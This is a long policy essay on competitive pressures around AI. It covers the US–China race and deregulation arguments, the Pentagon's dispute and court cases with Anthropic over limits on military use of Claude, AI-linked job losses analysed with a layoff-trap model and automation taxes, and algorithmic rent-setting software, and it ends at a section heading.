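In international relations, a "security dilemma" arises when one state's efforts to protect itself look threatening to another, which responds in kind. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI could make the dilemma worse. Intelligence agencies can count planes and missiles, but nobody has a reliable way to measure a rival's AI. Some writers think the first state to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, could dominate all the others. A government that believed this would fear losing its independence if it held back, which is worse than the loss of customers a company would face.

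Both governments have behaved as this account predicts. Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that the US rejects a global pause because it expects authoritarian rivals to ignore one, while China endorses general principles but opposes any framework that might contain its progress. Both countries signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, but its only firm commitment was to meet again. China also softened its rules on generative AI that year, dropping a plan to license every service in advance. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks such leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

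### The race as an argument

In *An AI race for strategic advantage*, Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018) distinguished between an actual AI race and talk of one. They warned that either could encourage developers to neglect safety or make conflict more likely, and they looked for ways of describing AI that would encourage cooperation. ÓhÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025). The AI Now Institute focuses more on who benefits, and argues that the industry uses talk of an "arms race" to win government support and avoid scrutiny.

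Abiri, a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, collected examples from AI companies' responses to the White House's 2025 request for advice on AI policy. OpenAI warned that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030, and proposed a voluntary partnership with the government in place of varying state laws. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic asked the government to remove barriers to rapid deployment.

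In 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, Facebook's head, Mark Zuckerberg, prepared notes for a Senate hearing that included the point that breaking up his company would strengthen Chinese ones. Facebook faced the threat of a monopoly case, not an AI safety law. Large companies could use the same argument against any rule they feared. The argument may still be true even when it is convenient for them, so Abiri also asks whether deregulation would make a country safer.

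### Three assumptions about deregulation

Abiri calls the policy of winning first and regulating later the "Regulation Sacrifice". It makes sense only if a country can turn extra speed into a lasting lead, if safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and if arriving first improves security more than rushing harms it.

Abiri's best evidence is on whether leads last. These figures from Stanford University's AI Index show how far the best American model led the best Chinese one.

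| Test | Earlier lead | Later lead |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, where users choose the better answer | 9.3% (January 2024) | 1.7% (February 2025) |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 17.5 points (end of 2023) | 0.3 points (end of 2024) |
| MATH, competition mathematics | 24.3 points (end of 2023) | 1.6 points (end of 2024) |

The US lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and, in 2024, nearly twelve times as much private investment. Abiri attributes this to knowledge spreading through published models, security breaches and researchers who change jobs, and to the rapid fall in the cost of matching an existing model.

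The figures exaggerate the convergence somewhat, because scores on an old test bunch together as the best models approach full marks. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind the leading American ones. Chinese developers match each American advance fairly soon, but the United States has stayed ahead by making new ones. A lead of a few months becomes more valuable if AI speeds up AI research, since more happens in each month. A narrow lead can support Cruz's conclusion as well as Abiri's, because it may be worth less but can be lost through a short delay.

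Abiri relies mostly on evidence from other industries to assess whether rules slow developers. Britain's financial regulator lets firms test new products under supervision, and participating firms raised about 15 per cent more funding. The US Food and Drug Administration's typical review time for a new drug fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months, even as approvals rose. These cases show that well-run regulation is faster than badly run regulation, but not that it is faster than no regulation. A 9.9-month review of each new AI model could erase the American lead over China.

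The Chinese evidence has the same weakness. China has required security assessments for public AI services since 2023, and Ó hÉigeartaigh found that they delayed Baidu's chatbot, ERNIE Bot, by roughly six months. Abiri rightly uses the case to show that China is no "wild west", but the delay also shows that a safety rule can slow a company down. Later Chinese models often passed their assessments within weeks.

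On the third assumption, Abiri considers cyberattacks and disinformation in the near term, then biological weapons, and eventually AI systems that nobody controls. In each case, a country that abandons safeguards endangers itself as well as its rival, especially if the rival soon has similar models. Much of this is a forecast, and it would not persuade an official who thought a few months' lead could decide a war. Rendall and colleagues take that possibility seriously, which is partly why they also oppose racing. A state that feared being overtaken might start a war to prevent it.

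### How talk can start a race

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so talking doesn't change what either side does. The example below instead assumes that both governments would rather hold back together than win recklessly, because the winner might lose control of the AI it had built. The numbers are invented, and the American result is listed first.

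| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

The best choice now depends on what each side expects. If American officials think China will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to them and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. They should hold back only if *p* is above two-thirds. If speeches about Chinese ambitions lower their estimate from 0.75 to 0.6, they will race, even though China's plans have not changed. China then has good reason to race too, which makes the speeches seem accurate.

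Companies that talk up a race to avoid regulation could therefore create the pressure they describe, turning a pretext into a real constraint. The danger is greatest if one side has not yet decided to race, and Rendall and colleagues think China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. But President Xi Jinping was already telling officials in 2018 to occupy the "high ground" in core AI technologies, so American talk is not the only source of Chinese ambition.

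### Telling a constraint from a pretext

Lobbying records and internal documents would be better evidence of motive than public statements. They could show whether a company mentions China only when a rule would cost it money, or also supports measures that would slow China at its own expense. Export controls on advanced chips are a good test because they cost American sellers money. Nvidia expected the controls to reduce its sales by $8 billion in a single quarter of 2025.

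If Beijing delays its own companies for the sake of other goals, it is not putting speed above everything, and an American rule that caused a similar delay would not necessarily let China win the race. The six months that Baidu lost are evidence of such delays. But the Chinese rules also require services to uphold "core socialist values", so they are partly a means of political control. They show that Beijing can choose to slow its companies, but not that it would do so to prevent a catastrophe.

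The US government has also had discretion. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban's supporters said the country would otherwise lose the race. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, and California and New York later passed laws on frontier AI. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the proceeds. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Even so, a government that thought every month of the race was decisive would be unlikely to let its rival buy chips that could help it catch up.

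The rivalry therefore explains the lack of a treaty better than it explains the lack of domestic rules. Neither country can easily check whether the other is keeping a promise to slow down. Many domestic rules, such as a duty to report accidents, would slow developers too little to affect who is ahead.

### What the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about

The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. Anthropic's terms always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI would kill without a human decision. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest account of what followed. For most of two years the restrictions caused no trouble. The department gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance, and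 in July 2025 it signed an agreement worth up to $200 million.

That autumn, officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept the two exclusions. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law did not account for what AI could do with information about Americans. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

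Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and said that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare the company a risk to the military supply chain or use the Defense Production Act, a law on essential goods, to compel it to serve the department without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

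The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that no company working with the military could do any business with Anthropic, even outside defence work. The formal designation followed on 3 March. Congress wrote the supply-chain laws to deal with sabotage, and Lawfare, a publication on national security law, identified only one earlier use.

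NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose. The dispute was therefore about who should decide how Claude could be used. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends the government's position that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but a supplier of essential military technology should not keep control over lawful uses of it. One official complained that Anthropic had suggested the Pentagon telephone it for permission whenever it needed an exception. That would be a serious problem in a battle. But the exclusions were only written terms, since Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor switch it off.

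### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the government's measures in March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the company's right to free speech by punishing it for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. She also found no evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its own models. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are hard to inspect.

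Lin noted that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, the Pentagon's negotiator told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Within weeks, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using Mythos, a new Anthropic model with strong cybersecurity skills, according to news reports she cited.

The federal appeals court in Washington, DC reached the opposite result under the other law. In April it refused to suspend the designation, weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interference in a war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was the defence secretary's job, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records. The same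 two judges had stressed how unpredictable AI is at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That concern applies equally to the companies that replaced Anthropic, so it cannot explain why the Pentagon singled Anthropic out.

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed three major pro-government panel rulings since 2018. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case.

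### Who stepped in

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. It said the contract allowed all lawful purposes but ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons where law or policy required human control. These stated terms resemble what Anthropic had wanted. The main difference is that OpenAI relied largely on existing law and policy, whereas Anthropic wanted limits that would apply even to lawful uses. In a memo to staff, Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater".

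One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year also switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it.

### A replaced supplier or a punished one

A writer who favours competitive selection as an explanation would say the episode went as expected. One company kept a limit, a rival accepted looser terms the same day, and the Pentagon got its AI. Hegseth's threat to go elsewhere was believable only because other suppliers were willing. If all the leading companies had insisted on the same two exclusions, he would have had to accept them, compel the companies or build his own models.

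A political-economy writer would emphasize the Pentagon's role as the buyer. It set the terms, made them a condition of every contract and punished the company that refused. Hegseth's January order applied to every supplier, as a common safety rule would, but it required them to give up restraint. Competition among the suppliers made the order easier to enforce.

Some facts fit only the second reading. Replacing a supplier means buying from someone else, which Lin agreed the Pentagon was free to do. The Pentagon didn't need to forbid defence contractors to use Claude in unrelated civilian business to do that. Nor does a buyer need to threaten a company with compulsion if an equally good substitute is available. Neither Trump nor Hegseth mentioned China in his announcement. Both accused Anthropic of trying to "strong-arm" the military, which suggests they were defending the government's authority.

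OpenAI's decision is harder for the political-economy explanation to account for, because the government had not threatened OpenAI as it had threatened Anthropic. OpenAI may have wanted the business or feared that another company would take it. It may also have feared the government, since every supplier had just seen what could happen to a company that refused. Four technology trade associations filed a brief supporting Anthropic, as did employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity. Firms that feared similar treatment would have had more reason to help Anthropic than firms that saw it only as a weakened rival.

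### The five questions

The Pentagon gained leverage from having other suppliers to turn to, while Anthropic gained it from having other customers, since it could lose military contracts and still sell to thousands of companies. The harm from a lost safeguard therefore grows with the number of rival suppliers and shrinks with the number of independent customers. We can't make the same comparison for the US–China race, because only two countries are near the front.

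Both sides had a choice. The Pentagon had worked under the two exclusions since 2024 and said it planned neither use, so keeping them would have made little difference to its work in the short run. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the full ban stood, but still refused to drop them. Its revenue kept growing fast, but Lin's order had blocked the broadest measures, so that growth doesn't show how much revenue refusal would have cost without the courts.

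OpenAI quickly took Anthropic's place as a contractor, but the government's interest in Mythos shows that the government could not replace everything Anthropic made. Export controls had a similar result between states. Chinese companies responded to the loss of American chips by stockpiling, renting computing power abroad and training models more efficiently, but they remained some months behind. In both cases, the party that withheld a scarce resource still had some influence afterwards.

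If a race between states ended in a loss of control over AI, owners and officials would share the losses, so both governments have a reason to want a treaty. By contrast, the two uses that Anthropic excluded, surveillance and autonomous weapons, would mainly harm the people watched or attacked. The supplier's owners would collect the revenue and have little reason to ask for a common rule.

Anthropic's refusal did not change the Pentagon's policy. A court limited the punishment but left the department free to buy from companies that accept its terms. An act of Congress forbidding the two uses would bind the Pentagon and every supplier, so under both explanations it should work better than one company's refusal. Competition with China is a much stronger objection to banning autonomous weapons than to banning mass surveillance. If China built autonomous weapons that reacted faster than people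 can, American commanders would be under pressure to match them, but no Chinese advance would require the United States to put its own citizens under mass surveillance.

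## Layoffs attributed to AI

The United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs in 2026, roughly 1.5 million fewer than if growth had continued at its 2005–19 pace. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) attributes the estimate to the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

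If AI caused some of these layoffs, employers may have automated because they feared losing to rivals that did. They may also have automated because owners keep the money saved on wages, which would be true even without rivals.

### How far AI is the cause

Layoffs were only part of the change. The researchers found that employers had mostly cut back by no longer hiring. The researchers name AI as one possible cause, along with higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom. The decline began too early for AI to explain all of it. According to the Burning Glass Institute's *Axios Macro* (2026), the main white-collar industries have been losing jobs since late 2022, when ChatGPT had only just appeared.

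The best evidence that AI contributes to job losses concerns young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by 16 per cent relative to other jobs, after the researchers controlled for firm-wide shocks. Employment of experienced workers held steady. The losses were concentrated in jobs where AI does the work instead of helping a person do it, a pattern that high interest rates alone would not easily produce. The sociologist Antonio Casilli objects, in *Young Workers Haven't Been Replaced by AI*, that economists are looking for these workers in the wrong places, and payroll records do generally leave out freelancers.

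Surveys of workers find much less damage. When YouGov asked 1,250 Americans in the summer of 2026, about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, and about 9 per cent credited AI with a promotion or other advancement, according to SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026). But the survey could not detect the people the Burning Glass researchers think are missing, those who would otherwise have been hired.

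Chatbots can do much of the work in call centres, so these are an obvious place to look for replacement. Worldwide call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*. It has fallen year on year for eight quarters in a row, after 62 quarters without a year-on-year fall. In middle-income countries, half of the call-centre workers who move to other jobs go into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. About one in nine moves into a better-paid field such as technical support or software.

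The Philippines is an exception. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that the country's outsourcing industry is still growing and employed about 1.9 million people in 2025. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that one reason may be that AI makes language less of a barrier, so companies can hire across borders more easily. Some jobs lost in the United States may therefore have moved to the Philippines.

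AI has therefore probably reduced the hiring of young people in some office jobs, but nobody has shown that it accounts for most of the 1.5 million.

### The layoff trap

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 jobs. Its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of them unnecessary and predicted that most companies would reach the same conclusion within a year. Block had employed fewer than 4,000 people at the end of 2019, so it may also have hired too many.

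Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) cite Dorsey's remark in *The AI Layoff Trap*, which asks why firms would keep replacing workers if they could all see that unemployed people make poor customers. Their model has four parts:

1. A sector has *N* identical firms. A worker does a task for a wage *w*, and AI does it for *c*, so automating a task saves *s* = *w* − *c*.
2. Firms automate the easiest tasks first. When a firm has automated a share α of its tasks, fitting AI to the next one costs an extra *k*α.
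3. Displaced workers recover a share η of their lost pay from new jobs or benefits. Workers spend a share λ of their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore removes ℓ = λ(1 − η)*w* of demand.
4. The firms split the sector's revenue equally. The firm that automates a task keeps all of *s* but loses only ℓ/*N*, and its rivals lose the rest.

A firm acting alone stops automating when *k*α = *s* − ℓ/*N*. If all the owners decided together, they would stop when *k*α = *s* − ℓ. The difference between the two values of α, ℓ(1 − 1/*N*)/*k*, is the excess automation.

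Suppose the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, λ is 0.5, η is 0.3 and *k* is 1. Automating a task then saves 0.7 but removes 0.35 of demand. Once firms have automated 35 per cent of their tasks, integrating the next one costs 0.35. Together with the lost demand, that cancels the saving, so the owners as a group should stop there. But if there are ten firms, each bears only 0.035 of the 0.35 in lost demand, so it keeps automating until it reaches 66.5 per cent of its tasks.

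The last two columns follow from the model's formulas. They compare each outcome with a sector that has not automated anything.

| Firms | Tasks automated | Change in profit, as a share of the original wage bill | Workers' income, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, or all acting together | 35% | +6.1% | 76% |
| Two | 52.5% | +4.6% | 63% |
| Ten | 66.5% | +1.2% | 53% |
| Very many | 70% | 0 | 51% |

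Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that a monopolist would not automate too much, because it would bear all the lost demand itself. They also conclude that the race to automate hurts owners as well as workers, so the excess automation is waste rather than a transfer from labour to capital. With very many firms, the whole gain from AI disappears.

In this example, owners lose only relative to what they could have earned by coordinating. Two firms still do much better by racing than by not automating at all. But if each automated task removed slightly more than 0.35 of demand, racing would leave firms in a sector with very many firms worse off than if none had automated, as in a strict prisoner's dilemma. If workers spent all their pay in the sector and recovered none of it after losing their jobs, and if AI cost nothing to integrate, every firm would automate everything and lose 0.3 per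 task.

In this example, workers' income still falls by a quarter at the level of automation that is best for owners. A government that valued a dollar of wages at even half a dollar of profit would allow no automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use the owners' optimum to show that there is a case for intervention even if the government gives no weight to workers' income.

Cheaper AI raises the actual and ideal levels of automation equally. But if AI also produces more per task than a person, each firm expects to take customers from the others by automating, and actual automation rises further above the ideal. These gains cancel out when every firm automates. Falling wages would weaken the incentive to automate, but would end it only when people earned little more than the machines cost.

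### Where the lost demand goes

The example assumes that workers spend half of their income on products from their own employer and its direct rivals. No real industry comes close to that. A dismissed call-centre agent, for example, spends almost nothing on call-centre services. If λ is 0.01, the level of automation that is best for the owners rises to 69.3 per cent. An industry with very many competing firms still automates 70 per cent, so the excess is only 0.7 percentage points.

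Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a model of one sector understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. They may be right about the total harm, but their reply undermines their claim about monopoly. A company would have reason to limit automation only if it owned much of the economy. One that dominated a single industry would automate almost as much as competing firms, because other industries would bear most of the lost demand.

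The model's measure of welfare also includes firms' losses more fully than buyers' gains. In the basic version, firms always sell everything they make by cutting prices when demand falls, which helps anyone who still has money to spend. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge, in their discussion of more productive AI, that their measure misses some of this benefit. Part of what they call waste is therefore a gain to customers, and the restraint that would benefit all the owners would work partly as a cartel does, at customers' expense. The model also leaves out any attempt to revive spending, such as a central bank cutting interest rates.

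No firm closes in the basic model, so all the excess comes from incentive effects. The cost of holding back is modest in the model, although Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas write that no firm can afford to do so. If one firm out of ten stopped at 35 per cent while the others reached 66.5 per cent, it would forgo profit equal to about 5 per cent of its original wage bill. A very profitable company could bear that for years, but a call-centre operator with thin margins probably could not.

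They expect the trap to appear as falling profits during mass layoffs, but accept that job losses have not yet been large enough to test this. For now, the paper describes a danger and does not explain the missing 1.5 million jobs.

### Automation that saves little

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo argue that firms automate too much partly because taxes and wages make workers cost firms more than they cost society. Their explanation does not depend on firms losing customers.

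In an invented example, a supermarket pays $20 an hour for a cashier, including $5 in taxes. A self-checkout machine costs $19 an hour, including 50 cents in tax. The supermarket saves $1 an hour by installing the machine, but the government loses $4.50 an hour in tax unless the cashier soon finds an equally well-paid job. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so automation" because it displaces a worker while adding little to productivity. A supermarket with no nearby competitors would make the same choice.

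In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated that American labour faced an effective tax rate of 25.5 to 33.5 per cent, while the rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 per cent in 2000 to 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform. More generous rules for writing off investments accounted for about half of the fall up to the 2010s. Congress let the most generous write-off shrink from 2023, then restored it permanently in July 2025.

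They calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent for labour and 27 per cent for capital. Moving to those rates from the system of the 2010s would have raised employment by about 4 per cent and reduced the range of automated tasks by about as much. Overall welfare would have risen much less, by the equivalent of 0.38 per cent of consumption.

Two Washington research groups dispute this approach. The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the tax burden on automation hurts workers* points out that the supermarket example leaves out any useful work cashiers do after machines replace them. ITIF (2020), a think tank that promotes technological innovation, rejected an MIT report's similar tax comparison and argued that higher taxes on machinery would significantly reduce wage growth. Both objections are strongest when new equipment makes a firm much more productive, and weaker for the machines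 Acemoglu and colleagues want to discourage, which barely pay for themselves.

Wages can have the same effect as taxes. Some jobs pay more than the worker could earn elsewhere, for example because of a union contract or a licensing rule, and economists call the difference a rent. Suppose a factory pays $27 an hour to someone whose next-best job pays $20, and a machine can do the work for $25. The owner saves $2 an hour by using the machine, but a machine that costs $25 has replaced labour worth $20 to society, and the worker is $7 an hour worse off.

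In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. On average, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than the workers' alternatives. It explained 52 per cent of the growth in wage inequality between groups of workers, and lost rents made up about a fifth of that. Cost savings from automation raised productivity by 3 per cent over the period, but the choice to automate well-paid tasks cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of the gain.

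The period ends before generative AI. The machines were mostly industrial robots and office software, and most of the people affected had not been to university. In the newer payroll figures, the youngest and lowest-paid workers lost ground. If employers were using AI mainly to avoid high wages, we might expect experienced staff to lose ground first. Perhaps AI can do a beginner's tasks but not yet a senior colleague's.

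These findings partly support the political-economy explanation, because they show that laws and bargaining determine which jobs owners gain most from automating, and that owners can profit while society gains very little. The findings do not show that an individual employer had a choice. The firms in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model compete and minimise costs, so one that kept paying $27 would be at a disadvantage.

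### What the Hollywood contracts changed

Hollywood's writers used their bargaining power to win limits on AI in 2023. The Writers Guild of America asked the studios for these limits before going on strike, but the studios offered annual meetings about technology instead. The studios accepted the limits after a 148-day strike. Under the contract, AI does not count as a writer, and a studio must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. Writers may use AI themselves if the studio agrees.

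Other entertainment unions then won their own rules on AI. Film and television actors struck in the same year and won requirements for consent and payment when studios use digital copies of them. In 2024 the film crews' union won a clause that no member can be required to write AI prompts that would displace another member. Video-game performers struck for more than ten months before they won protections for their voices and likenesses in 2025. Most of these clauses govern consent, pay and disclosure, and studios remain largely free to make fewer programmes or employ fewer people.

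By the Writers Guild of America's count, television writing jobs fell by 42 per cent in the 2023–24 season, because studios were ordering fewer series and the strike had stopped production. A contract can keep a studio from giving a writer's job to AI, but it does not protect writers when the studio orders fewer shows.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas dismiss collective bargaining, arguing that firms would break any voluntary agreement to limit layoffs. In Hollywood, however, the limits are part of a binding contract that a union can enforce against every studio that signs, and the union's members are well placed to notice a breach. Owners caught in a prisoner's dilemma might have volunteered for this common rule, but the studios did not. This is unsurprising because writers are a tiny part of the film audience, so the studios would have lost almost no customers by replacing them.

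### Taxes, basic income and agreements

The table applies Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's formulas to the earlier example with ten firms.

| Policy | Tasks automated | Best level for all owners together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 35% |
| Basic income | 66.5% | 35% |
| 30% tax on profits | 66.5% | 35% |
| Workers receive all profits | 63.6% | 35% |
| Eight of the ten firms act as one | 46.9% on average | 35% |
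| Retraining that doubles the pay displaced workers recover | 68% | 50% |
| Tax of 31.5% of the wage on each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income fails in the model because everyone receives the same payment, whether or not they have a job. Firms sell more, but they still lose as much as before when they replace one more worker. A tax on profits fails because it reduces the profit from every choice by the same proportion. If one plan earns $100 and another $90, a 30 per cent tax leaves $70 and $63, and the firm still chooses the first.

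Sharing profits helps only slightly, because most of what workers spend goes to other firms. The model assumes that a firm still maximises profit even when it gives all of it away. But workers who controlled a company might accept lower profits to keep their jobs, as far as competitors' prices allowed.

Agreements between firms to limit automation could work in principle, but each member could earn more by leaving. With eight firms in the agreement and two outside it, the members would automate 42 per cent of their tasks and the outsiders 66.5 per cent. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that firms cannot easily check how much their rivals have automated. Retraining narrows the gap between how much firms automate and how much is worthwhile, because it makes automation less harmful and so raises the worthwhile amount.

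Only the tax closes the gap completely, because it charges each firm for the demand its rivals lose. The right rate is ℓ(1 − 1/*N*), which is 0.315 with ten firms. It would have to be higher if AI also produced more per task than people do. If the government spent the revenue on successful retraining, the necessary rate would fall over time.

Scott Santens, who campaigns for a basic income, replies in Forward Future's *Economists just proved UBI can't stop AI layoffs* that basic income changes nothing in the model because the model treats it as a constant. He is right, and Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas themselves warn against reading their result as a verdict on every design. Santens also argues that a secure income would let displaced people retrain or wait for a better job, which would raise η. That is possible, but his main evidence, that Alaska's annual payment to residents did not reduce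 overall employment, does not show that people who lost a job went on to earn more. He would tax automation to fund the basic income, and the two policies are compatible.

Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, prioritizes creating jobs over giving people cash. Irwin and Brown report that he wants governments to use the revenue from AI-driven growth to create work in care, education and public services. He argues that workers can demand better pay and conditions when employers compete for staff. His plan would therefore increase workers' bargaining power as well as their spending.

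It is less clear who would enact an automation tax. Owners in the model do better with the tax than without it only if they get the revenue back. With ten firms and no tax, the race to automate raises profits by 1.2 per cent of the original wage bill. A tax with a full refund raises them by 6.1 per cent, but if the revenue leaves the sector, they fall by 4.9 per cent. If the government gives the revenue to workers, who spend half of it in the sector, profits rise by 0.6 per cent, which is less than without the tax. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas would prefer to spend the revenue on displaced workers, so they should expect firms to oppose the tax even though it is meant to help them.

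The record of such taxes fits that expectation. In 2017, the European Parliament rejected a robot tax. South Korea's policy that year, which newspapers called the world's first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas acknowledge that a country acting alone could also drive automated work abroad, so they suggest international coordination or charges at the border.

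Tax officials would also have to decide what counts as automation. Payroll records can show that a bank dismissed 500 clerks, but not that a new company automated work it would otherwise have hired clerks to do. This is a serious problem if automation reduces employment mostly through less hiring rather than layoffs. Lower taxes on wages would avoid it, because the government could cut them without identifying which machines replaced which workers. Acemoglu and colleagues consider a tax on automation mainly for cases where Congress will not correct the wider imbalance between taxes on labour and capital. Their tax would stop firms from automating a task unless doing so cut its cost by more than about 10 per cent, and they estimate that it would raise employment by 1.14 per cent.

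### The five questions

If the layoff trap is at work, more rivals should mean more automation, although a second firm is enough to produce half of the maximum effect. Acemoglu and Restrepo mention a force that works the other way. An employer that dominates local hiring must often raise everyone's pay to attract one more worker, which gives it an extra reason to buy machines. Comparing towns with one large office employer to towns with many would help show which force is stronger.

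Most companies still seem to have a choice about whether to cut staff because of AI. In *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work*, Rike and Buchanan (2026) report on two McKinsey surveys. In the first, 32 per cent of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year. In the second, 14 per cent said it had, and two-thirds reported little or no change. Companies that have kept their staff have so far stayed in business. Call-centre operators have less choice. The head of one, TaskUs, has said that AI agents could cut the cost of customer support by 25 to 50 per cent, and a client could save a great deal by switching to a supplier that lowered its prices to match.

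A call-centre supplier that refused to automate would probably lose contracts to one that automated. But growth in the Philippine call-centre industry suggests that many clients still want people to answer the telephone, so companies are replacing workers more slowly than the technology would allow.

In the worked example of the layoff trap, owners earn less than they would if they all limited automation, but no less than they did before AI arrived. With a somewhat larger loss of demand, they could earn less than before. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's account, owners gain. Employers' behaviour fits this account better, because no industry has petitioned for an automation tax the way the Staffordshire potters petitioned for a law on child labour.

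Bargaining changed the rules in Hollywood, where the unions could stop production and the contracts bound all the major studios. This combination should work whether the harm comes from corporate power or competitive pressure. Call-centre workers rarely have either advantage, because a client can send its calls to another company or another country.

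## Rent-setting software

In the layoff trap model, harm grows with the number of competitors. Rent-setting software should show the opposite pattern, because its critics say it raises rents by keeping landlords from competing. RealPage, a Texas company, sells programs that recommend a rent for each flat in a building. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) estimate in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* that landlords used these programs for about 4.2 million American flats in 2023, roughly a fifth of those in apartment buildings.

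### How the software recommended rents

Landlords gave RealPage information they would not normally show a competitor. Its YieldStar program collected occupancy rates, lease renewals, discounts and the rents other participating landlords charged, according to reporting summarised by the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank. According to RealPage, the program first used a building's own rents and vacancies to determine whether a rent should go up or down. It then used pooled data from many landlords to estimate how strongly renters would react, and so how large the change should be.

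Managers could accept the recommended rents or review them, and they reportedly accepted 80 to 90 per cent. The US Justice Department alleged that RealPage pushed customers to let the software accept its own recommendations automatically. According to the White House's Council of Economic Advisers (2024), a manager who rejected a recommendation had to give a separate business reason for each floor plan. The department also objected to features that limited rent cuts and to meetings where competing managers shared sensitive information (National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*).

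Outsiders do not know whether the software calculated the best rent for each landlord or for all its customers together. This matters because renters can leave one expensive building more easily than they can avoid a rent increase at every building. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses 3.26 per cent of its tenants if it alone raises the rent by 1 per cent. If all the large, professionally managed buildings do so, they lose only 1.3 per cent.

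Suppose a building has 100 tenants who each pay $1,500 a month, of which $500 is profit. A 1 per cent rent increase brings in $15 from each tenant who stays. If only this landlord raises rents, the increase brings in about $1,450 but costs $1,630 in lost profit from tenants who leave. If all landlords raise rents together, it brings in about $1,480 and costs only $650. Landlords are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, which keeps rents down and so protects tenants. Software that set rents for the whole group would let landlords escape this dilemma.

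### The Justice Department's case and the new laws

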